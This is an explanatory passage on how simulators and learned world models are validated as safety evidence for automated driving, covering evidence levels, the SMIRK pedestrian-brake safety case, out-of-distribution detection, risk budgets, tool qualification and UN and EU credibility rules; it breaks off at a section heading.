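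Most world models are also hard to inspect while they run. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) examined 163 papers that present world models, and only six described a way to look up the objects in the scene or their physical properties during a run. With most world models, a tester therefore has to use the generated picture to estimate how far the car is from a pedestrian, usually with another neural network that makes its own mistakes.

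### What follows a swerve that no driver made

A world model learns from recorded driving, so its training data show only the consequences of actions that the recorded drivers took. Oefinger and colleagues call the lack of evidence about other actions the action-coverage gap. Statisticians call the underlying problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one way of acting would turn out using data collected under another. The estimates are reliable only where the two ways of acting overlap.

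Suppose a model has learned from careful drivers who keep long distances and change lanes gently. The driving system under test follows more closely. On a wet motorway at 30 metres per second, the car in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary van 24 metres ahead. The system has 0.8 seconds and swerves. To clear the van, it must move 2 metres sideways, which requires a sideways acceleration of

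$$a = \frac{2d}{t^2} = \frac{2 \times 2}{0.8^2} = 6.25\ \text{m/s}^2$$

If the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the wet road is 0.5, the tyres can supply at most $0.5 \times 9.8 = 4.9$ m/s². The real car would move less than 1.6 metres and hit the van.

Suppose a driving system is tested in a learned world model and steers into a van in the next lane. No recorded driver did this, so the training data contain no such crash, only lane changes in which the car reached the next lane. The model may therefore generate a lane change with no collision, and the system would pass the test. The model could also keep the car in its lane despite the unfamiliar steering command, or blur the van into the road, and any of these three sequences could look realistic.

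Recordings can mislead a model about ordinary actions too. Human drivers who keep their speed as they approach a crossing have often seen that the pedestrian is waiting. The model may learn that pedestrians wait whenever a car keeps its speed. A driving system that has failed to notice a pedestrian will also keep its speed, and the simulated pedestrian will wait for it.

In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 12 video world models for errors in how vehicles move. For reference, they simulated drives in 10,080 combinations of vehicle, road grip, manoeuvre, speed, scene and light. The driving simulator CARLA drew the images, and CarSim, an engineering program, calculated the vehicle's motion. The researchers then estimated the vehicle's motion in each model's videos and compared it with the reference. Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference score for the vehicle's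 path. No model reached 92% of the reference score for dynamics, which includes whether the acceleration exceeds the tyres' grip and whether the motion changes correctly on a more slippery road. Visual quality was only weakly related to these results. CarSim could serve as the reference in place of a physical car because engineers can validate its equations separately.

### Five levels of evidence

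Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models, drawing on existing methods for accrediting simulators. A model must meet the requirements of each level before it can reach the next:

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | The world looks plausible, which supports no claim about the driving system | Scores for visual quality and stability over time |
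| L1: Action-robust | The world responds to actions, and different actions have different results | Generated drives that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2: Envelope-declared | Results are valid within a declared range of conditions and for a limited time | A description of the training conditions, a limit on how far the simulation drifts, and a detector that refuses inputs outside the range |
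| L3: Failure-attributable | Testers can detect failures at and beyond the edge of the range and trace them to the simulator or the driving system | Known signs of failure outside the range and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, good results in simulation predict good results in reality and count as safety evidence | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

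A model at L1 may turn left on command but take the corner at an impossible speed. L2 is the first level at which results can be valid evidence about the driving system, because the developer must check the simulated reactions against real behaviour. The range of conditions at L2 depends on the training data, unlike an ordinary operating domain, which the developer chooses. Results from outside that range never count as evidence, even at L3.

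For L4, a developer would also need a limit on the simulator's error, because the error can be large even when the correlation is high.

Oefinger and colleagues describe the levels as an initial proposal and leave open whether they are sufficient together, whether they overlap and whether they are in the right order. The order seems debatable, since a developer could measure the correlation between simulated and real outcomes without any procedure for attributing failures. General methods for declaring a training range and refusing inputs outside it don't yet exist. L3 also needs records of real failures, which are scarce.

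### Better pictures, worse driving

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two public world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 scenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each model generated a video from a commanded path. A separate neural network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
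|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD adjusted to give more weight to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time until the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista scored better than Epona on both measures of visual quality, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose between them on visual quality would have picked the simulator that responded less accurately to the driving system.

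Both models passed L1, but that is a low standard for a test environment, because it requires only that the commanded manoeuvre appears significantly more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Even Epona generated the wrong manoeuvre in almost half its videos, and both models were poor at starting and stopping. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes about two seconds at a deceleration of 7 m/s², so Vista's error would typically pass the limit before the car stopped.

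The 1.8-metre limit is also lenient. It is half the width of a US lane, so it keeps the centre of the car in the lane but not necessarily its sides. A car 1.8 metres wide would need an error below 0.9 metres to stay entirely inside. The measurement error is almost that large, as the network that estimates the paths was wrong by 0.77 metres on average in tests on real videos.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers scored existing Vista videos but generated Epona's through their own adapter, and the models differ in design, size and training data. One pair of models can show that visual quality and command-following may diverge, but not how often. The time limits measure only how closely the models followed commands. The researchers didn't check the videos against real vehicle motion or test whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs, so neither model has reached L2.

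### Driving in a generated world

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores driving world models on 24 measures in five groups. The groups cover whether the generated video is stable and realistic, whether software can rebuild a consistent three-dimensional scene from it, whether a planner can drive in it, whether perception networks trained on real images still work on it, and how people rate it. In the driving test, a planner trained on real data controls the car, and the score multiplies the quality of its driving by the share of the route it completes.

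No model was best on every measure. Models with realistic textures often broke the laws of physics, and visually appealing videos could reduce the accuracy of perception networks by 30% to 50%. In almost all the models, the planner crashed or drifted off the road.

Liang and colleagues attribute these crashes to the world models, but a company testing its planner would attribute them to the planner. Either could be right, since planners make mistakes and world models can generate roads that bend in impossible ways. A benchmark score for the planner and world model together can't show which one caused a crash. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use.

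### Why searching for failures finds simulator errors

Developers use search programs to look for failures because random tests of a good driving system rarely produce any. As the system improves, a larger share of the crashes found in a faulty simulator are false. Suppose a system would really crash in 1 scenario out of 100,000, and the world model reproduces all those crashes but also invents one in every 1,000 scenarios. Ten million simulated scenarios would then contain about 100 true crashes and 10,000 false ones. If the developer made the system ten times safer, the true crashes would fall to about 10, but the false ones would remain.

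Searching for dangerous scenarios makes this worse. The search ranks scenarios by apparent danger, which depends on both the real danger and the simulator's error, so the top-ranked scenarios tend to be ones where the error increased the apparent danger. The search also moves towards unusual scenes and actions, where the world model had the least training data. Riccio and Tonella's image generators had a similar problem when they appeared to fool a classifier by turning a 5 into a 6.

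In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,219 dangerous events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator. They classified 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 690, or 57%, as artefacts of the simulation. One kind of artefact they describe is an emergency stop caused by a gap in the road on the simulator's map.

They then compared ways of selecting 100 events for a test campaign, both from the TeraSim events and from an artificial collection designed to resemble a world model's output, with duplicates and artefacts mixed in. Their own method, WM-Cov, rewards danger, realism and variety, and penalises repetition and likely artefacts.

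| Selection method | TeraSim: valid failures | TeraSim: artefacts or invalid events | Artificial collection: valid failures | Artificial collection: artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous | 100 | 0 | 61 | 25 |
| Most varied | 17 | 58 | 47 | 2 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 76 | 0 |

Selecting the most dangerous events picked up many artefacts from the artificial collection but none from TeraSim. When the share of artefacts and duplicates in the artificial collection was raised to 55%, two-thirds of the most dangerous events were artefacts or invalid. TeraSim had 230 valid failures and 230 collisions, so its artefacts were apparently all cases of hard braking, which rank below collisions for danger. Selecting by danger therefore works poorly only when the simulator's errors look as serious as real crashes, as they would if a world model made a pedestrian appear directly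 in front of the car.

WM-Cov received a score for how likely each event was to be an artefact, so its zeros show only that it avoids artefacts somebody has already identified. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels on 141 events, the labels agreed completely on which events were artefacts but matched exactly in only 41% of cases overall, mainly because of disagreements about which failures were duplicates. The researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves, so the labels still need an independent check.

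### When a generated test counts

A simulator prompted for a rainy night with a pedestrian may produce a dry afternoon without one. Cui and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a tester requests, those the simulator produces, and those for which it produces valid evidence. If a tester requests ten conditions and the simulator produces eight, but only five appear in a plausible run that isn't a duplicate, valid coverage is 50%. Safe runs also count if they are plausible.

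The researchers tried this accounting on DriveArena, a public platform in which one program moves the traffic and a generative model called WorldDreamer generates the camera images. They made 360 requests, using two planners and six descriptions of weather and traffic. All produced some output, but only 304 produced a complete run. Of the 5-second runs, 97% were complete, compared with 72% of the 7.5-second runs. One planner produced no response at all in the longer runs in ordinary cloudy weather. A count of requests would have included these runs as tests. The researchers did not independently check the realism of the images, so even a complete run isn't yet evidence of safety.

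They also propose that a test campaign may end when recent runs add almost no new valid coverage or new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare and no required condition is missing. In the artificial collection, WM-Cov reached this point after 66 runs, while selecting for variety took 109.

A developer can use the rule to tell when more simulation under the chosen conditions would produce little that is new. A world model that never generates skid marks would reach that point sooner than one that does, so stopping early could be the result of a gap in the simulator.

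### Tracing a crash to its cause

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who disappeared from view for half a second. If the pedestrian was behind a parked van, the driving system should have allowed for someone stepping out. If the world model stopped drawing the pedestrian, the crash is the simulator's error. The driving system lacks the same information in both cases, so its behaviour alone can't show which one occurred. The tester needs to know where the pedestrian was and whether anything blocked the view. DriveArena's traffic program records the positions of road users, but a world model that returns only video does not.

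Changing one part of the test at a time can help a tester find the cause of a crash. A tester who has the simulated positions of obstacles can give them to the planner, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. If the car still crashes, the planner or the simulated motion is at fault, and the tester can use a vehicle-dynamics program such as CarSim to check whether a real car could have moved that way. If the crashes stop, the tester still has to find out whether the perception network misread a realistic image or the world model generated an unrealistic one, and real images of similar scenes would help with this. Oefinger and colleagues suggest calibrating the whole procedure against records of real failures, including occasions when a human had to take over from the driving system.

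These checks all start from a crash. In the wet motorway example, the world model lets the car avoid a crash, so the car passes the test and nobody has a reason to investigate. To find such errors, developers would also have to examine a random sample of successful drives, starting with whether the tyres could have produced the movements shown.

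## Building the safety argument around the simulator

To use a simulator in a safety case, a developer has to connect proofs, coverage measurements, track tests and run-time checks in a single argument. Its top claim is that the system meets its safety requirements in its declared domain. That claim rests on four others:

1. The system is safe on everything the simulator produces.
2. The simulator covers the declared domain.
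3. The simulator's images and motion are accurate enough.
4. The system detects inputs outside the simulated set and handles them safely.

The fourth claim can make up for a weakness in the second. If a generator cannot render worn paint, the car may still be safe as long as it detects the unfamiliar road and slows down. Nothing makes up for a failure of the third claim, such as a generator that renders every lane marking 20 centimetres out of place, because real images still look like generated ones and no detector would flag them.

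The fourth claim requires checking whether the generator could have produced the road ahead. A GPS receiver can detect that the car has left its approved area, but it can't make this check.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for learned components, provides a structure for such an argument. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument, drawn as a diagram of claims, assumptions and evidence. The process is iterative, so after a failed test the developer may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

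The guidance covers only the learned component. It explicitly assumes that the safety requirements of the whole system are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle must justify that assumption. The guidance is written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error.

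### An emergency brake that exists only in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, and published the whole safety case, along with the software and data. SMIRK runs in Pro-SiVIC, one of the two commercial simulators Borg had compared earlier.

They deliberately kept the operating domain narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, through open green fields. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing upright or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

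Borg and colleagues chose the pedestrians who might cross this road from Pro-SiVIC's catalogue of objects. The catalogue had eight suitable figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. It had no girls or female construction workers, so the operating domain has none either. The simulator therefore helped define the domain, even though the developers also described the domain in writing.

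Scripts moved each figure through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, direction and distance. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road, to represent objects for which the car should not brake. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and the cylinder. They held back a businesswoman, the boy, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for the final verification, which engineers from another company led.

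### What SMIRK has to do

When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK checks the camera image with a version of the object detector YOLO. If YOLO reports a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

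SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Failing to brake could kill the pedestrian, but the driver can still use the brake pedal. Braking for something harmless, which the developers call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it, so SMIRK has a detector that can cancel braking.

Relying on the driver can be risky, though, because a driver who expects the car to brake may react late when it doesn't. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

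The developers turned the top requirement into numerical limits. For example, SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. They took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed in tests that SMIRK could meet it. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

### How the detector works

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how much it differs from familiar data, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors measure the distance to the training examples, and others use the network's own confidence in its answer. SMIRK relies on the tendency of autoencoders to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

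$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a value in the original image, $\hat x_i$ is the corresponding value in the copy, and $n$ is the number of values. If the score exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames show.

At first, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to affect the score. So they cut out the area around the detected object and stretched it to a standard shape. This version detects cones, but it runs only after YOLO has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot help when YOLO misses a pedestrian.

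Calibrating a detector means choosing its threshold. A developer can control false alarms using familiar images alone. If 99% of them score below the threshold, the detector will raise about six false alarms a minute at ten images a second. To measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, the developer also needs examples of them, which someone has to choose.

SMIRK's developers set the threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of cylinder images in their validation data. At close range, the scores for cylinders and people overlapped, so the developers switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away.

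### Fewer false detections, more missed pedestrians

On the verification images, the detector had these effects:

| Measure | Limit | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
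| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needs the detector to meet the limit on false detections, and it rejected every cube and pyramid when using it. But within 80 metres, the detector also discarded about nine correct detections for each false one it removed. This ratio depends partly on the data, because only 3% of the images had no pedestrian.

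The last row of the table casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but they compare the results with a limit of 3%. With the detector on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, probably because he looked unlike the three figures used to train the autoencoder. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that range should show the worker. On that basis, SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of those images, above the 7% limit. The developers checked this limit separately for the boy, whom they considered the most difficult case, but SMIRK missed him in only 0.81% of the images.

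SMIRK did better in complete simulated drives. In all 25 drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, it started braking at the first possible frame. It avoided a collision in all but two, in which the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres away. In 13 drives towards a geometric shape, it never braked. It also passed when the developers repeated the drives with every numerical setting changed by up to 10%.

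### Unfamiliar inputs from a familiar simulator

The cylinder used to set the threshold and the shapes used to test the detector all came from the simulator that produced the training data. The tests show that the detector can tell a cube from a person when the same software draws both, but not how it would respond to a deer or a scarecrow.

This circularity is hard to avoid in any safety case built on a simulator. The fourth claim concerns inputs that the simulator cannot produce, so the developer cannot use the simulator to test it directly. Even millions of simulated outliers would give the developer no certainty about those inputs.

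A developer could remove one kind of scene from the simulator, such as night scenes, before building the detector, and then test whether the detector flags those scenes. This would at least measure how it responds to one known omission. Real photographs would make a better test, but a detector trained on simulated images might flag nearly all of them because real textures look different. The car would then hand over control constantly, and raising the detector's threshold to prevent this would also let more unfamiliar inputs through.

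*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, the 2025 review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli, identifies several problems that better test images would not solve. Detectors perform worst on inputs that look almost familiar but mean something different. Reconstruction error, which SMIRK uses, is less accurate near the edge of the familiar data. A detector's measured performance also depends heavily on which outliers the tester chose, and many learned detectors have no theoretical guarantee.

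Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar scene safely and fail in a familiar one. SMIRK's construction worker belongs to the declared domain, and YOLO usually recognised him. Only the autoencoder flagged him as unfamiliar, and rejecting him made the car less safe. The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the detector. SMIRK responds by not braking, which is acceptable only with an attentive driver.

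The reviewers advise developers to specify a detector in measurable terms, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs it must catch at a given false-alarm rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". In a safety case, the developer would also have to say which unfamiliar inputs the figure refers to.

### What SMIRK's safety case says about real roads

The AMLAS argument for SMIRK contains a counterpart to each of the four claims:

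| Claim about a simulator | Counterpart in SMIRK's safety case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe on what the simulator produces | SMIRK meets its requirements on the verification data | 208,884 images and 76 simulated drives |
| The simulator covers the declared domain | The verification data are sufficient for the domain | Scripts that vary the figure, speed, direction and distance |
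| The simulator is accurate enough | The test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will run | Both are Pro-SiVIC |
| The system handles what lies outside | SMIRK monitors its inputs for errors and responds acceptably | The autoencoder, tested on geometric shapes |

The second and third claims are easy to support because SMIRK runs only in the simulator. Its developers defined the domain by what Pro-SiVIC could show and excluded any test scenario they could not script in it. For a real car, these claims would be the hardest to establish.

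Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically analyse how its safety case would carry over to one. They expect the requirements to transfer, but the work on data and deployment would have to change most. In their simulated world, only the clouds move unless a script adds something, so the network saw very few examples of non-pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature.

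SMIRK's design follows PeVi, a pedestrian warning system that often gave different results in Pro-SiVIC and PreScan. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing the results with physical tests. They have demonstrated how much work a complete safety argument takes, even for one pedestrian on an empty road. The AMLAS process alone requires 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence.

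### A budget for the risk

A developer can see which of the four claims needs the most work by giving each one a share of the total risk. Let $q$ be the share of inputs in service that fall outside the simulated set, and $m$ the share of those that the detector misses. Let $r$ be the failure rate on inputs inside the set. If every missed input could cause a failure, and the system safely handles every input that the detector catches, then

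$$P(\text{failure}) \le q\,m + r$$

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is outside, the detector misses 10% of those, and the system fails on 1 in a million of the rest. These numbers are only illustrations:

| Outside the simulated set | Missed by the detector | Failure rate inside | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 100 in a million |
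| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

In the top row, 99% of the risk comes from inputs that the simulator does not cover. Proving the system safe on every simulated input would reduce the total only from 101 to 100 in a million. Improving either coverage or detection by a factor of ten would reduce it to 11.

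If the car also fails to stop safely in 1% of the cases that the detector catches, this adds another 9 in a million to the risk, nine times the risk from all the inputs inside the set.

So far $r$ has been a failure rate in the real world, whereas a proof or a simulated test gives the rate in simulation, $r_{\text{sim}}$. The developer therefore has to add an allowance $e$ for inputs on which the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality:

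$$P(\text{failure}) \le q\,m + e + r_{\text{sim}}$$

The four claims correspond, in order, to the simulated failure rate $r_{\text{sim}}$, coverage $q$, accuracy $e$ and detection $m$. If $e$ were 1 in 10,000, it would double the risk in the top row. A set of track tests the size of Fremont and colleagues' 23 runs is far too small to establish a rate that low.

All these rates have to reflect the operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in service. A developer learns little about risk from a proof that covers 90% of the possible states if the car spends most of its time in the other 10%. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues weight each wrong answer by the probability of the input that causes it (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). The total corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general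 standard for functional safety. Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassifying a random input by combining the operational profile with evidence that small changes to an input don't alter the answer (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021).

Because consecutive video frames are so alike, it usually makes sense to calculate these rates per encounter, such as one approach to a pedestrian.

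### Which numbers a developer can justify

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, published a fuller version of this budget. Their formula, which leaves out one negligible term, is

$$p \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{caught}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1 - p_{\text{flagged}})$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is an upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from tests, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of inputs outside the intended scope. $p_{\text{caught}}$ is the share of in-scope failures that a run-time check catches, and $p_{\text{flagged}}$ is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the system recognises. The formula is close to the simpler budget, with $q = p_{\text{out}}$ and $m = 1 - p_{\text{flagged}}$, but it also accounts for the in-scope failures that the run-time check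 catches.

In their example, a network looks for stop signs on German roads. The target is that it misses a sign without giving a warning no more than 0.2% of the time, with 99.99% confidence. They add one consideration at a time and calculate how high the tested failure rate may be:

| Consideration added | Highest tested failure rate allowed |
|---|---|
| None, tests only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of inputs are outside the scope | 0.15% |
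| A run-time check catches 30% of the network's failures | 0.21% |
| GPS recognises 49.5% of out-of-scope inputs | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have the wrong label | 0.15% |

Wrong labels can hide failures. If a test image shows a stop sign but is labeled as having none, the test won't count a miss as a failure. With tests alone, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. Allowing for wrong labels lowers this to fewer than 64.

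A simulator can label each scene from its configuration, but the image may not match that configuration, as happened with generators that turned a 5 into a 6. Such a mismatch can hide a failure just as a labelling mistake can, so a developer has to allow for it in $e$. Kläs and colleagues also require test data that the developers did not use in training and that represent the intended scope, but they don't work out how to quantify a failure to meet either condition.

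They give credit for GPS because a developer can estimate how often the car will be abroad and how reliably the receiver will detect this. They consider it "questionable" to give a learned out-of-scope detector any credit in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

Following that advice, the developer in the earlier example would have to set $m$ to 100% instead of 10%, and the total risk would rise from 101 to 1,001 in a million. The developer could then reduce it only by improving coverage or adding simpler checks, such as GPS. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 1 input in a million falls outside the simulator's domain, the developer would need about 3 million independent real images, all of them inside it.

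### The simulator as a safety-critical tool

A faulty simulator can cause harm indirectly by making a faulty brake look safe. Safety standards already deal with software that can hide faults in this way, such as compilers and test programs, through tool qualification. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) accordingly requires a developer to establish the quality of the simulation tools before using them to test a safety-relevant function.

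Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, a developer first assesses a tool's possible impact. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* says this includes whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. A simulator that defines a safety claim could fail to detect an error. The developer then rates the likelihood that someone would prevent or notice the tool's error. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists three ratings, for high confidence, medium confidence and everything else.

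The two ratings together determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Despite the name, a higher level means the tool needs more scrutiny, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. If a developer repeats every important simulated test on a track, someone will probably notice the simulator's errors, so the simulator may stay at level 1. If the simulated result is the only evidence, the simulator belongs at level 3.

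In aviation, DO-178C governs airborne software and its companion DO-330 covers the tools used to develop and check it. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim, which is that a tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" it replaces or automates. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, summarises the qualification levels, from 1 for the strictest to 5:

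| What the tool could do | Most critical software | Least critical software listed |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Fail to detect an error, when its results justify dropping other checks | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Fail to detect an error | Level 5 | Level 5 |

A simulator that only adds extra tests would fall in the bottom row, and one that replaces other tests would fall in the middle row. If it also supplied the training images, its errors could end up in the network's weights. That resembles the danger in the top row, although the images never become part of the airborne software. This matters for SMIRK's approach, which uses one simulator for the training data, the test data and the outliers.

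The neural network verifier also counts as a tool, because a bug could make it report a proof when a counterexample exists. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how to qualify a verification tool under ISO 26262 by running it on a set of test problems. According to the paper, a subset of cases is enough because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate. This is reasonable for a verifier, since an engineer can prepare problems with known answers.

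A generator could reproduce every image in such a test set and still be unable to generate skid marks. Qualification can therefore show that a simulator runs reliably and that its developers control changes to it, but not that it covers the declared domain.

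## Credibility rules for simulators in road-vehicle approval

Before approving an automated vehicle, an authority has to decide how far to trust the manufacturer's simulator. European and UN rules handle this through a credibility assessment, in which the manufacturer documents that the simulator is good enough for the way its results will be used, and an assessor examines the evidence. The newest of these rules, which the UN adopted in June 2026, specify what the manufacturer must document but don't set a required level of accuracy for the simulator.

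### Two regulations, two kinds of legal force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The forum adopted two texts because two treaties govern vehicle rules, and some countries have joined only one. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, both texts contain the same technical requirements. Neither text covers driver assistance.

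Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. It doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country in the agreement should start the process of putting some or all of the GTR into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

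UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. The UN (2026) notified the member countries of the regulation on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

### What the safety case must contain

GlobalAutoRegs' register entry *ADS* (2026) summarises the GTR's main requirements. A manufacturer must run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also present a safety case and monitor its vehicles once they are in use.

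Approval depends heavily on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the GTR does not prescribe a single measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". AUTOCRYPT says the overall target is to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

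The rules on coverage are more specific. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* lists them, though Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has an interest in making them sound demanding. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios and what metrics and targets it used to decide that the scenarios cover the ODD and its boundaries. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself. The assessor then considers "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", meaning simulation, track and road, so a gap in one kind of test can be acceptable if another kind fills it.

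Under these rules, the manufacturer declares the domain first and then uses the simulator to test the system within it, so it can't define the domain as whatever the simulator produces. The safety case could include a proof that covers every simulated configuration, but the manufacturer would still have to show how those configurations relate to the declared domain. SMIRK's developers, who took their pedestrians from a simulator's catalogue, would have to explain why those pedestrians include no girls.

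Scenario coverage can also be high when image coverage is low. A test plan might count "pedestrian crossing in rain" as covered after a thousand simulated runs with different speeds and starting points. If the simulator draws the same clean road every time, the runs test the camera on only one kind of wet road. The definition of coverage that Foretellix quotes concerns driving situations and the abilities the vehicle demonstrates, so a manufacturer could score well on both without simulating worn road paint.

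### From European law to the UN rules

The European Union had already put a credibility assessment into law in August 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles for set areas, set routes and automated parking. Its preamble calls for criteria to judge results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that produce a simulated test. The regulation lists heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras as examples of critical scenarios, so manufacturers have to deal with some of the conditions hardest to simulate.

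The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, then published guidance with an appendix on assessing virtual toolchains. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) added guidance on approval tests and the ODD. The UN regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, applies to systems whose driver must watch the road throughout. It has an annex on credibility, with almost the same title as the EU's, and an annex of physical tests. In July 2024, the group drafting the rules for automated driving received a proposal to turn earlier UN guidelines into binding credibility provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2024).

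For some uses, the EU still relies on a list of prescribed tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed automated valet parking beyond the earlier limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year. It also added test scenarios, such as stopping for the smallest road user the car can detect when that person is behind a curve or near the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require further scenarios. A list of tests is practical for a car park, where the speed limit is 30 km/h and the layout is known, but nobody could write a comparable list for a whole city.

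### The assessment step by step

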